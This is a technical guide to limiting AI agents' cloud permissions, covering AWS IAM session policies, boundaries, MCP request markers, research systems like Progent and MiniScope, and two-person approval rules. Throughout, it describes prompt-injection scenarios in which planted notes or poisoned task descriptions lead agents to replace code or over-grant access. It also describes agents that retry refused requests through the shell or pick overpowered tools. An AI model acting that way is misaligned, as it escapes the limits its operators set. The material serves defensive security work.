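Some access systems cannot grant permissions narrower than a role. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes an agent used in a financial process for checking customers' identities. The agent's tools received broad permissions because the IAM system could not tie a credential to one task. Nobody had misused the tools, but the agent could do more than any single case required, and the access review contained no justification for that. In a regulated business, an auditor can object to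 this before any attack happens.

Two measurements suggest that much access goes unused. Parkinson and colleagues report that 1% of permissions are used, a figure from Microsoft's 2023 *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, which covered several providers' clouds. Microsoft publicised the report while announcing new identity products, so it had a commercial interest in a striking number. In a 2022 academic study, *Characterizing the Security of GitHub CI Workflows*, Koishybayev and colleagues found that 99.8% of workflows had excess permissions. That percentage counts a workflow with one excess permission the same as one with fifty, so it doesn't measure how large the excess is.

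Neither figure is about AI agents, and an unused permission may still be necessary. Ana, for example, may go a year without using her emergency access to production.

### Writing the list by hand

The most direct method is to have someone who knows the work list the actions and resources the task needs, and have a colleague check the list. In the experiments in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), each task came with a reviewed list of permitted actions and resources, and the service checked every request against the list before carrying it out. The model could not write or extend the list. After a refusal, the agent had a separate chance to recover.

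Nothing the agent reads can change such a list, but somebody has to write it. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) object in *MiniScope* that writing correct policies takes considerable expertise, and that rules fixed in advance often don't fit what the agent's task turns out to involve. A fixed list works best for recurring jobs, such as repairs to the same report.

A task may also have no single smallest list of permissions. Ana's agent could get example refunds from the test table or from last month's archived report. Reading each source requires a permission that the other does not, so neither list contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines this problem and notes that the reviewers of one benchmark discarded cases where it was unclear which tool carried more privilege. Ana's company has to choose, and the test table is the better source because the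 archived report contains real customers' names.

### Deriving the list from logs

A company can also let the agent work for a while and see what it uses:

1. Run the task several times in the test environment with fairly wide permissions.
2. From the log, list the action and resource in each request.
3. Strike out requests that the task did not call for, and add any rare but necessary ones that the runs missed.
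4. Ask the accountable person to approve the list, and repeat the exercise when the task changes.

For this to work, the company must have turned on data events in CloudTrail, and the agent must already have its own identity.

The third step is necessary because a log records only what the agent did, which may be more than it needed. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 AI agents in 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary over 30% of the time. Copying permissions from those agents' logs would give them access that their tasks don't require.

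Parkinson and colleagues suggest automatically counting how often an agent borrows each permission. If the agent has borrowed the same one in enough of its recent tasks, the owner receives a proposal to make it permanent. They treat frequent use as evidence that the agent needs the permission, but not that holding it all the time is safe.

### Predicting the list from the task description

Neither method helps much with a task that nobody has seen before. A classifier can predict the necessary permissions from the task's description, and Noyan measured how good such predictions are.

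The 600 task descriptions come from an earlier paper, Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*. A language model generated the tasks for six departments of a synthetic company and labelled each task with the permissions it needs, from a list of 15 that includes reading a database and sending email outside the company. An independent expert's labels agreed almost perfectly with the model's. Noyan trained a small language model called RoBERTa-large on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100.

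The classifier gives each permission a confidence between 0 and 1, and the system grants the permission if the confidence is high enough. In the recommended setting, the riskiest permissions need a confidence of at least 0.8, the middle group 0.6 and the safest 0.4. Noyan also weighted the permissions by risk. Four permissions count for 3 points each, eight for 2 and three for 1, so an agent with all 15 has an exposure of 4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31 points.

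| What limits the agent | Average points removed | Share of exposure removed | Tasks denied something they needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Its department's role | 8.65 | 27.9% | 2% |
| The task classifier | 26.11 | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both | 26.15 | 84.4% | 23% |

Few companies give every agent every permission, so the first row is a generous baseline. A company like Ana's already limits permissions by role. The classifier still removed 78.3% of the exposure that remained with roles alone.

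The score counts every permission removed, including those the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The last column is therefore needed to interpret the score. When Noyan combined the role with the classifier, the role removed a further permission from two tasks, and both tasks needed it. The classifier left an average of 4.89 points per task, of which only 0.53 were excess, so it did not reach its score merely by refusing everything.

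Before the experiment, Noyan decided that the system would be fit for real use only if it denied something necessary in fewer than 10% of tasks and its average precision (the share of granted permissions that were correct) reached 0.90. No setting met both conditions. Handling external email with a fixed list of allowed cases reduced the share of tasks with such denials from 21% to 18%.

Noyan blames the excess mainly on the list of permissions. "Read a database" covers both harmless and sensitive tables, and it alone accounts for 34% of the risk-weighted excess. IAM can make finer distinctions, but a classifier for Ana's role would have to choose among 18,000 pairs instead of 15 labels, and the experiment did not test anything on that scale. The training and test tasks also came from the same six departments, so the classifier may have partly memorised what each department usually needs.

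### Calculating it from a plan

MiniScope replaces the prediction with a calculation. The agent submits a plan listing the calls it intends to make. MiniScope uses each service's OAuth scopes to determine which calls each scope allows, and ranks scopes that allow more calls as more sensitive. It then solves an optimisation problem to find the least sensitive set of scopes that covers the plan. The user approves any scope the agent does not yet have.

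Zhu and colleagues gave the same plans to language models and asked for the smallest sufficient set of permissions. The commercial models found it 70–83% of the time, and the open-source ones 20–34%. None of these models was newer than 2025, so current ones may well do better. But a solver can compute the exact answer, and doing so added only 1–6% to the running time, so there is little reason to ask a model instead.

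Zhu and colleagues also examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more access than their functions required. ChatGPT's Google Calendar connector requested scopes that allowed 12 kinds of call when 5 would have been enough. It could have changed or deleted events, although its interface only allowed reading them.

MiniScope bases permissions on the agent's plan, which may not match the task. If a refund note leads Ana's agent to plan a deletion, MiniScope will correctly calculate the smallest scope that permits deletion, and the user has to notice the problem. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the user had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the user was.

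*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting authorization to the exact operation the user requested. An ordinary permission to transfer money lets an agent send any amount to anyone, even if the user only asked it to send $100 to Bob. In the paper's system, PAuth, each service derives the expected call from the user's words. For example, if the task is to pay off a quarter of a Citi balance from a Chase account and Citi supplies a signed balance of $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi. A payment of $101 would need the user's explicit approval. In tests, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 altered calls.

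Those results apply to tasks with only one correct reading, and Sharma and colleagues assume that the user reviews every task carefully before submitting it. Ana's request, "Fix the missing refunds," does not specify which lines of code should change, so no service could derive the right change from it. PAuth also requires each service to interpret the task, and Ana's company cannot make AWS do that.

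### Letting the agent ask for more

The MCP standard recommends that agents start with minimal access and request more when they need it, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends temporary credentials and just-in-time access for elevated permissions. A person or system then has to distinguish reasonable requests from those prompted by an attacker.

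Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, divide this work between a language model and a solver, a program that can determine whether one set of rules allows anything that another does not. For Ana's agent, it would go like this:

1. Before the agent reads anything, the model turns Ana's request into a policy, P₁. It allows the agent to read the report's code, settings and log.
2. The log reveals that the fault involves refunds, so the model proposes P₂, which also allows the agent to read refund tables.
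3. The solver finds that P₂ allows requests that P₁ does not, so the change needs approval.
4. The agent learns which table holds the test refunds. The model proposes P₃, which covers only that table. Everything P₃ allows, P₂ allows too, so the change takes effect automatically.
5. A refund note tells the agent to replace the production code. Even if the model proposes a policy that allows this, the solver detects the expansion and stops it from taking effect without approval.

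Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the emails, files and web pages an agent reads during everyday tasks. Without protection, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 2.5% under the initial policy alone. With policy updates, the rate fell to 1.0%, even though every expansion was approved automatically. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the policies. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so a reviewer would see few prompts.

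Most of the protection therefore came from choosing a narrow set of permissions before the agent had read anything hostile. The main tests used GPT-4o, an old model that attackers could mislead fairly easily. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it, so a company with a newer model has less to gain from Progent.

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) adjusts access at every step. By default, it treats read-only tools as low-risk and tools that change something as high-risk. An agent that proposes only low-risk calls can use all the low-risk tools. If it proposes only high-risk calls, it can use only the tools it proposed, and a separate model judges each call against a summary of the task's progress. On AgentDojo, AgenTRIM had a lower attack success rate than the benchmark's own defences and completed more tasks than an unprotected agent.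 But the agent's proposal determines which high-risk tools become available, so the safety of a high-risk step depends on the judging model. Treating read-only tools as low-risk would also be wrong for Ana's company, where reading a customer's payments can itself be harmful.

The elastic least privilege proposal by Parkinson and colleagues would put a price on access. An agent would borrow permissions for a limited time and pay for them from a budget that refills. Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. Leaving aside a surcharge for repeated requests, the cost per minute is

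cost = (sum of the weights) × 1 / (1 − φ)

where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already has. Their example forbids one session from combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change things. With one of the three, the multiplier is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system refuses the third outright.

In a hypothetical example, a coding agent has read public comments and now has to repair a build. Read access to the code counts for 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Read and write access together count for (1 + 3) × 3 = 12, because write access adds a second property. An agent that held both for 20 minutes would accumulate 240 units. One that read for six minutes, added write access for another six and then gave up both would accumulate 93, including a small surcharge.

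This is only a proposal with a simulated example, and Parkinson and colleagues leave open whether agents would respond to the prices. They concede that a budget limits how much access an agent has and for how long, but not the harm it can do in that time. They therefore recommend forbidding irreversible actions or requiring approval each time.

### Granting too much or blocking the work

People complain about missing permissions and rarely notice excess ones, so a company needs to measure both. The results from Noyan show what a company gives up on one side to gain on the other:

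| Classifier and confidence required (high / middle / low risk) | Average excess points per task | Tasks denied something they needed |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, 0.8 / 0.8 / 0.8 | 0.42 | 27% |
| RoBERTa-large, 0.8 / 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.53 | 21% |
| RoBERTa-large, 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.97 | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.7 / 0.5 / 0.3 | 1.12 | 11% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 is a general-purpose model from Anthropic, which received six examples and no special training for the test.

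Noyan favours the stricter settings for a security control because an attacker can't use a permission the agent doesn't have. That is right for any one task, but strict settings can also lead engineers to avoid the control. If Ana's agent fails on one task in five, she may go back to running an agent on her laptop, where it has 18,000 permissions. A strict classifier could then leave the company more exposed than a looser one. Much depends on how quickly somebody can deal with a refusal. Engineers will look for ways round it if that takes a day, but an approver who responds within a few seconds is probably not reading the request.

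For the sales report, Ana's company can avoid most of this by writing the 12 permissions by hand and correcting them from the log after a few runs. Prediction is more useful for unfamiliar tasks, but even then the company should set an upper limit by hand and send any request beyond the prediction to a person.

### When someone has tampered with the task

A prediction is only as trustworthy as the task description it is based on, which Ana may not have written. If a program passes customers' complaint tickets to an agent as tasks, a complaint could include a sentence claiming that the repair requires access to every customer's payments. Noyan warns that the classifier "will faithfully over-grant on a poisoned description". The experiment used only legitimate tasks, so the 84.4% does not measure protection against someone who can write the description.

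The other systems rely on similar assumptions. Shi and colleagues assume that the user's request is benign. Zhu and colleagues trust the user's instructions but not text the user has pasted in from elsewhere. This is more realistic, since people often paste an error message or an email into a request.

One remedy is to set the permissions before any outside text reaches the model that chooses them. CapScope, the system described in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), does this for coding agents. It predicts an upper limit on permissions for the whole task before it has access to the repository's text or any tool output, and sub-agents get their permissions from within that limit. Ana could write one sentence describing the task, and the program could attach the customer's complaint only after setting the permissions.

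The company can also keep some limits that do not depend on the description, such as the department's role, although the role removed only 27.9% of the exposure in the experiment. Noyan also tried rules against dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and making web requests. These rules changed nothing while the classifier worked. Without the classifier, in three departments they removed 11.5–13.6% of the exposure that the role allowed, and in the other three they removed none.

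The rules also blocked between 6% and 31% of legitimate tasks in the departments where they had any effect. In the data department, which was worst affected, 28 of 90 tasks lost the web access they needed because the department's role also allowed reading uploaded files. None of the 28 had to read one. Noyan suggests blocking a combination of permissions only when the agent tries to use both. That would have allowed 56 of the 57 tasks blocked across the three departments, but nobody has yet tested it with a working agent.

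An attacker can also stay within the permissions that the task needs, and Shi and colleagues state that Progent can't stop such attacks. With only its 12 permissions, Ana's agent could still read a misleading refund note and propose a fix that counts some refunds twice. IAM would allow every request, and Ben would receive the faulty fix as an ordinary change to review.

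## Limiting the agent to less than its deployer may do

The report agent needs at most 12 permissions, but the list has no effect until AWS denies everything outside it. The company can enforce the list by giving the agent credentials with fewer permissions than Ana's. Alternatively, it can leave her credentials as they are, have AWS mark requests made through an agent, and restrict only those requests. Narrower credentials protect more, but marking is easier to introduce on engineers' laptops.

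### Session policies

To attach a session policy, a program calls `AssumeRole` with the name of a role and the text of the policy. The credentials it receives allow only actions that both the role and the session policy allow. AWS recommends making a separate call each time an agent uses a tool. One role can then serve several tools without giving each tool all of the role's permissions.

For the refund repair, the policy could be:

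```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    { "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["lambda:GetFunction", "lambda:GetFunctionConfiguration"],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:lambda:eu-west-1:111122223333:function:sales-report" },
    { "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "logs:FilterLogEvents",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:logs:eu-west-1:111122223333:log-group:/aws/lambda/sales-report:*" },
    { "Effect": "Allow",
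      "Action": "dynamodb:Query",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:dynamodb:eu-west-1:111122223333:table/test-refunds" }
  ]
}
```

This policy pairs each of the four actions with its own resource, so it leaves out the meaningless combinations among the 12. A session of the production role with this policy attached would have four permissions instead of 18,000. AWS's sample code attaches a much looser ready-made policy, `ReadOnlyAccess`, which prevents deletions but still lets the agent read anything the role can read.

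AWS's *API Operations* gives a limit of 2,048 characters for the text passed with the call, which is enough to list about thirty resources. A company with a longer list has to store it in managed policies in its AWS account. The call can refer to up to ten of these policies.

The program that requests the credentials also chooses the session policy, which is a weakness. On AgentCore, that program is often the agent's own code. If the agent can also write and run new code, a refund note could lead it to make the same call without the policy, and AWS would return credentials with the role's full permissions. The limit is reliable only if the model cannot influence the call, for example because a separate server makes it and gives the agent only the result. On a laptop, Ana or her agent can remove the limit by switching to her ordinary profile.

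Nobody can change a session policy after AWS has issued the credentials. To narrow the agent's access halfway through a task, a program has to request a new session, and the old credentials keep working until they expire. AWS's sample code sets the session length to an hour, and the minimum for `AssumeRole` is 15 minutes.

### Permissions boundaries

An administrator attaches a permissions boundary to the role, so the boundary applies to every session of that role, however a program requests the session. Ana can remove the boundary only if her own role lets her change boundaries. An assessor should check who holds `iam:PutRolePermissionsBoundary` and `iam:DeleteRolePermissionsBoundary`.

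A boundary is a good defence against carelessness. If somebody gives the agent a copy of Ana's production role with a boundary that allows only reading, the agent still cannot replace the report's code. A company can also let engineers create roles for their agents, provided each new role has the boundary. Ana would not have to wait for an administrator, which removes one of the usual reasons for reusing a broad role.

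AWS writes that boundaries and organization-wide policies restrict an agent "regardless of which role the developer selects". This is true of boundaries only if every role the developer could select has one. If Ana selects the production role for her agent, the boundary on the agent's own role has no effect. A boundary on the production role would restrict Ana too, as AWS acknowledges later in the same guide.

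The boundary also does not limit code the agent puts in a function that runs under another role. It should therefore leave out the permissions to pass roles and to replace a function's code.

### Organization-wide denials

A company's central security team can set a service control policy for one account, a group of accounts or the whole organization. Neither Ana nor an administrator of her account can remove it. The policy does not apply to the management account, from which the company runs the organization, so no agent should run there.

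A service control policy covers all principals in the accounts it applies to. A ban on deleting stored files would stop Ana and the deployment pipeline as well as the agent, so the policy needs a condition that limits the ban to agents. AWS suggests giving every agent role the same tag, such as `Usage` with the value `Agent`. The policy can then deny deletions to any principal with that tag. It should also stop people from editing the tag, since removing it from a role would exempt that role from the ban. The security team can also use the tag to list all agent roles and find those without a boundary.

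Resource control policies limit what anyone, including principals from outside accounts, can do to the company's resources. Companies combine them with service control policies and network rules into what AWS calls a data perimeter, which refuses requests from unexpected networks. If an attacker copied a hosted agent's credentials to another machine, requests from there would fail. The perimeter would not help if the attacker misled the agent into making the request itself.

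### How the limits combine

Let R be the permissions that the role's own policies grant. Let B, S and O be what the boundary, the session policy and the organization-wide policies allow, and D whatever any policy explicitly denies. Within one account, and leaving aside resource-based policies, the agent can use

(R ∩ B ∩ S ∩ O) − D

Suppose the agent's role is a careless copy of Ana's production role. The company has given it a read-only boundary and the session policy above, and the central team has banned agents from deleting stored files:

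| Request | Role | Boundary | Organization | Session policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the report's settings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read another program's settings | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Replace the report's code | Yes | No | Yes | No | Refused |
| Delete a stored file | Yes | No | No | No | Refused |
| Read customers' payments | No | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

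If a programmer forgot the session policy, the agent could read other programs' settings, but it still could not replace code or delete files. It could not read payments either, because the role does not grant that.

### GetScopedCredentials

Ana cannot easily narrow the session she already has. `AssumeRole` works only if a role's trust policy admits her, so an administrator has to prepare the role first. An older call, `GetFederationToken`, can issue credentials with only some of the caller's permissions, but it requires an IAM user's long-term key. AWS's *GetFederationToken* documentation recommends the call only where the company can protect that key, usually on a server. Ana signs in through the company's login system and has only temporary credentials, so AWS does not let her make the call.

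In late November 2026, AWS launched a call named `GetScopedCredentials`. Steele considers it "extremely relevant to limiting agents' access" but does not explain how it works. The name suggests that a program can use it to get narrower credentials from the ones it holds. If so, Ana could limit her own session without an administrator, and the limit would probably combine with her role as a session policy does. She could also undo the limit, because she would still have the original credentials. The limit would restrict the agent only if the agent could not reach those credentials.

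Before using the call, a company should check whether the narrower credentials can take on other roles and whether a resource-based policy can bypass the limit.

### Google Cloud and Azure

The other large providers have only partial equivalents:

| AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Session policy | Credential Access Boundary, which Google built for its Cloud Storage service | No general equivalent, though a shared access signature can give narrow, temporary access to storage |
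| Permissions boundary | Principal access boundary, which limits the resources a principal can reach but not the actions | None |
| Organization-wide denial | Deny policy on the organization, a folder or a project | Azure Policy, or a deny assignment on a deployment stack |

Google's deny policies can name the principals they apply to, so a company can write one that applies to its agents. Azure Policy can block the deletion of certain kinds of resource, but it does so regardless of who makes the request. A deployment stack, a group of resources that Azure manages as a unit, is more useful here because its settings can stop everyone except a few listed principals from changing or deleting the resources. A company could list only its deployment pipeline, which would prevent both engineers and agents from changing those production resources directly.

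Azure has no permissions boundary to limit a role that is too broad, so a company using it depends more on giving each agent its own identity and a narrow role assignment from the start.

### Marking the agent's requests

If an agent on Ana's laptop shares her session, any limit on its credentials restricts her too. Marked requests avoid this problem.

When a request comes through one of the MCP servers that AWS hosts, the server adds two facts to the request context. `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true for all of these servers. `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` contains the address of the particular server, such as `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com`. Policies can use both as conditions. The company could add this one to Ana's production role:

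```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Sid": "DenyDeletionThroughAgents",
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": [
      "s3:DeleteObject",
      "s3:DeleteObjectVersion",
      "s3:DeleteBucket",
      "lambda:DeleteFunction"
    ],
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {
      "Bool": { "aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true" }
    }
  }]
}
```

If Ana deletes a stored file from her terminal, the request has no marker, so the denial does not apply and her role allows the deletion. If her agent tries to delete the same file through the AWS MCP Server, the marker is true and AWS refuses the request. Adding `lambda:UpdateFunctionCode` to the list would also stop the agent from replacing the report's code through the server.

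The central team can put the same condition in a service control policy. AWS gives an example policy that denies every action through its MCP servers across an organization. AWS advises companies that previously denied `aws-mcp:InvokeMcp` to switch to the new condition. For resource control policies, the company has to check that the service in question supports the markers.

Rules based on the server's address can be finer, but they are easy to get wrong. One of AWS's examples is meant to let agents manage EKS, the container service, only through the EKS server. Its deny statement applies whenever the address is not equal to that server's. Ana's own requests carry no server address, and IAM treats a missing value as not equal. The statement therefore blocks her requests too, although it is labeled as covering only other MCP servers. The version in AWS's longer guide also requires `aws:ViaAWSMCPService`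 to be true, so it doesn't block Ana's own requests.

On a role that only agents use, a denial that also matches requests with no marker can be an advantage, because it would block the agent's shell commands and leave the agent with access only through the server.

### Who sets the marker

AWS adds the two markers on its own servers, so neither Ana nor her agent can forge them or strip them from a request that passes through those servers. If the company runs an MCP server itself, the server's code has to mark the requests, which it can do by attaching session tags, such as `AccessType` with the value `AI`, when it calls `AssumeRole`. Policies can then check for `aws:PrincipalTag/AccessType`. CloudTrail records the tags in its entry for the `AssumeRole` call, and an investigator can use the session name to find the requests that followed.

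To rely on these tags, the company has to trust that nobody has altered the server's code and that every copy of the server adds them. It can reduce this risk by setting the role's trust policy to block any session without the tag. Every session of that role is then tagged, even if the code has a fault. The server could still use another role if its credentials allow it.

Steele's program for detecting agents on a laptop also depends on the client, since an agent could hide the traces the program looks for. The program does encrypt stored credentials with a key in the Mac's security chip, so an agent cannot simply read them from the disk.

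Steele suggests extending the program to use Touch ID, Apple's fingerprint check, for sensitive roles. This is more robust because the program would check for a person instead of an agent. Without the fingerprint check, an agent that loses its marker gets all of Ana's permissions. With it, an agent that cannot supply a fingerprint would not get the role. Ana could still touch the sensor out of habit when her agent triggers the request, so the prompt should show which program made the request and for which role.

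### Requests that the marker misses

A marker covers only requests that take the marked path, so it doesn't cover the agent's shell commands. If the server refuses a request, the agent might try again through the shell. AWS acknowledges this gap and recommends relying on narrow roles, boundaries and organization-wide policies to limit shell commands. It also suggests removing general-purpose tools from agents that don't need them. A hosted agent that only answers questions about data can probably do without a shell, but a coding agent needs one to run its tests.

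The marker may also disappear when one service passes work to another. If Ana's agent used the server to create a function that deletes files, AWS would mark the request to create the function, but not the deletions that the function later requests under its own role. The same may happen with CloudFormation, the AWS service that creates and removes whole groups of resources. AWS documents the markers on the calls its servers make to a service, but not whether the calls that the service makes next carry them. The company can test this by having an agent try to delete a worthless CloudFormation group in a test account. Until it knows the result, it can deny marked requests to create functions or to delete CloudFormation groups.

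Session tags have a similar limit. They disappear when the session takes on another role, unless the program that set them made them transitive, so that they carry over.

AWS describes a set of rules under which everyone may read, writing through an agent requires approval, and agents may not delete. IAM can enforce the rules for reading and deleting, but it cannot hold a write request until someone approves it, so the approval rule needs another system.

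### Rules about earlier actions

IAM evaluates each request on its own. It cannot apply a rule such as "an agent that has read customers' notes may not send anything outside the company", because the request to send contains no record of what the agent read before.

AWS released Dogwood in August 2026 for rules of this kind. According to *AI Agent Authorization Beyond Authentication* (McDaniel, 2026), Dogwood builds on Cedar, AWS's open-source language for access policies, and uses the sequence of an agent's earlier actions in deciding whether to allow a tool call.

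Dogwood seems well suited to Noyan's untested idea of blocking a dangerous combination only when an agent tries to use both parts. Ana's agent could keep its web access until it read a refund note, and lose that access from then on.

Such a rule depends on how complete its history is. Dogwood makes decisions about tool calls, so a company should check whether a script that the agent runs in its shell counts as one call or whether each action the script takes is counted. It should also check whether sub-agents share a history. If they don't, one could read the note and another could send its contents out without either breaking the rule.

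### Written rules and proofs

AWS announced Greenlight, which is in preview, on 1 December 2026. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, reports that customers set guidelines for their agents' behaviour and convert them into strict rules. Greenlight then uses automated reasoning, which proves statements by mathematical logic, to verify that the agents will follow these rules. Steve Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, said it examines access controls and other critical outcomes, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Uses Automated Reasoning to Verify AI-Agent Access Controls* (2026).

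AWS promises that companies will have to check each rule only once, instead of testing agents in one scenario after another. This is plausible for some rules, because a proof can cover every request that the policies could receive, including those that nobody thought to test.

But a proof applies to the formal rule, which may differ from what the company meant. Suppose Ana's company writes that agents may not destroy production data, and the formal version forbids every command that deletes a table. An agent could still destroy the data by overwriting every row with zeros, and the proof would remain correct. A proof about an agent's tools also does not cover other ways to reach the database, such as using a password in Ana's notes. So far, there is only AWS's promise that Greenlight, which is in preview, can keep agents within a company's actual intentions.

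Companies can already use proofs for the narrower purpose of checking whether a policy grants a particular action. IAM Access Analyzer can run this check. It has applied automated reasoning to customers' policies since 2019, although Wheatley writes that AWS had not offered such reasoning in customer services until recently. An assessor could use the tool to confirm that no policy on the agent's role allows `lambda:UpdateFunctionCode`.

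### What to choose for laptop agents

For an agent on a laptop, the most important step is to keep the deployer's credentials out of its reach, because it can otherwise bypass both a narrow role and a marker. Ana's company could do the following:

1. Create a role for laptop agents with few permissions, a boundary and the agent tag.
2. Run the agent in a container, or under a separate user account on the laptop, where that role's profile is the only one available. The configuration of each tool server should use the same profile.
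3. Add the denial for marked requests to the engineers' own roles. This gives some protection when an engineer skips the container or picks the wrong profile.
4. Ban the most harmful actions for all tagged agent roles across the organization.

Some engineers instead instruct the agent, in its settings, never to use their standard credentials. This may well reduce accidents, but the credentials still work if the agent ignores the instruction.

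If the company can take only one of these steps soon, the quickest is to deny marked requests, which requires one change to each role and no cooperation from engineers. This would not have helped in a case like PocketOS, though, where the agent sent its request directly to the provider.

### What to choose for hosted agents

A hosted agent runs on a separate machine from its deployer's, so the company can control all the agent's credentials. The agent should have its own execution role, with a boundary set by the security team. 林 reports that AWS's new agent identities can be managed centrally across accounts, which may later make this easier in a large organization.

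Session policies are worth the extra code if the agent has several tools or its tasks vary. The execution role then needs only basic permissions, such as writing logs, and each tool gets credentials for its own work. If the agent has a fixed set of tools and no shell, its own code can request these credentials, since the model cannot change the request. If the agent can run code it has written, a separate server should request them, and the execution role should not be able to take on the broader role directly.

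The report agent does one recurring job with four permissions. The company can write those into the execution role, attach a permissions boundary in case somebody later adds more, and leave out session policies.

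## Making approval depend on a second person

The report agent now has its own account on the code-hosting site, so a tool that only checks that the proposer and approver have different accounts would let Ana approve her own agent's fix. When the agent used her account, the same tool would have treated the proposal as hers and blocked her from approving it.

### Counting people

To prevent this, the company should count people instead of identities. Ana is the accountable person both for her own account and for her agent's. The check has three steps:

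1. Look up the accountable person for the requester and for each approver.
2. Ignore any approval that came from an agent.
3. Allow the change only if at least two different people remain among the requester and the approvers.

Let p(x) be the accountable person for identity x, r the requester, and A the set of identities with which people themselves gave approval. The rule is then

|{p(r)} ∪ {p(a) : a ∈ A}| ≥ 2

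| Requester | Approver | Identities | People who count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ana | 1 | 1 | Refused |
| Ana's agent | Ana | 2 | 1 | Refused |
| Ana's agent | Another of Ana's agents | 2 | 1 | Refused |
| Ana's agent | Ben's agent | 2 | 1 | Refused |
| Ana's agent | Ben | 2 | 2 | Allowed |

A tool that counted identities would refuse only the first of these.

The weakness is older than AI agents. A user could have a job in GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs, approve the user's own change, which met the required number of approvals although no other person had reviewed it. GitHub (2022) added a setting to block such approvals but left them on by default so that existing set-ups would keep working.

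Business software has similar rules for access requests. Under Oracle's *Advanced Access Requests Can't Be Approved by the Requester*, people cannot approve a request they submitted, even if they submitted it for somebody else. Infor's *Self-Approval Settings* can also stop the person who would receive the access from approving the request. This would help if Ana had a trainee file a request for her agent and then tried to approve it herself.

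The company also has to protect the record that links identities to people. If Ana could list Ben as the accountable person for her agent, she could approve the agent's requests herself and her approval would count as a second person's. Changes to the record should need two people as well, and an identity with no accountable person should not be able to request or approve anything.

### When one agent serves several people

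The person on record for an agent may not be the person who set its task. Suppose the company now lets Ben start the report agent, but the record still lists Ana. Ben asks the agent for a change and then approves it himself. The check identifies Ana as the requester and Ben as the approver, so it counts two people, although Ana may know nothing about the change. The check should use the person who set the task, as identified by a delegation token, and fall back on the person on record for scheduled runs that nobody started.

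Several people can also direct the same piece of work. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025), the agent, which works on tasks in the background, makes changes when someone with write access to the repository mentions it in a comment. Suppose Ana asks such an agent to restore the missing refunds, and Ben comments that it should also round each refund to the nearest euro. If the agent adds the rounding and Ben approves the result, two people have taken part but only Ben has considered the rounding.

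A stricter rule counts everyone who instructed the agent as a requester and requires at least one approver outside that group. Here a third colleague would have to approve. If the team is too small for that, Ben can request the rounding as a separate change, so that he and Ana approve each other's changes.

### Approving a text

A company can ask for the second person's approval when someone merges code into the shared copy, when someone receives temporary access, or when a particular operation is about to run. Ana's company asks for it at the merge.

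On GitHub, a proposed code change is called a pull request, and a repository can require a certain number of approvals before anyone merges it. GitHub applies a form of the counting rule to its own agent, Copilot. Under GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, someone who asked Copilot for a pull request may approve it, but that approval does not count toward the required number, so another reviewer has to approve it too. GitHub gives this rule for Copilot, and Ana's agent uses an ordinary account, so her company should test whether her approval counts. If it does, the company should add its own check that must pass before the merge.

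Ben approves the lines of code that the agent wants to add or remove, but several things can change after he reads them. The agent may push another version, so GitHub should be set to cancel approvals when that happens. The pipeline should also install exactly the version Ben approved, which it can identify by a hash (a short value computed from the files, which in practice changes whenever they do). The code may download a library whose contents change the next day, so the pipeline should use fixed versions of all libraries. The data can still differ from what Ben expected, and approving the code can't rule that out.

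Some code can also run before Ben approves anything. GitHub Actions jobs often test a change before the merge, and some of these jobs have access to secrets. By default, the jobs do not run on Copilot's changes until a human clicks a button. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes a setting that removes this step so that developers find out sooner whether the tests pass.

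If one of those jobs had a production credential, an agent could rewrite the job's instructions and change production from an unmerged pull request. The default setting would require one person, who could be Ana, to click first, but the new setting removes that step. Jobs that run on unmerged code should have no production credentials.

### Approving a time window

Other tools, such as Microsoft's Entra Privileged Identity Management and Google Cloud's Privileged Access Manager, require approval when somebody needs a powerful role for a short time. In both, a request expires if nobody approves it within 24 hours, and requesters cannot approve their own requests. In Microsoft's tool, the first approver to respond decides. Google's can require two rounds of approval, with up to five approvals in each, according to Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview*.

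The second person approves a role and a time window, but not the specific actions the requester will take. In a sample request in Google Cloud's *Approve or deny grants with Privileged Access Manager*, the requester asks for 45 minutes as a storage administrator, giving the reason "Renaming a file to mitigate issue #312", and the approver grants it. That role can also delete files, so an agent that received it could delete thousands of them without exceeding the approval.

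A narrower grant reduces this problem. Google lets requesters request a subset of the roles and resources available to them, and administrators can attach conditions that limit a role to particular resources. Requesters can also end their access early. But they can schedule access up to seven days ahead, and the reason for it may no longer apply when it begins.

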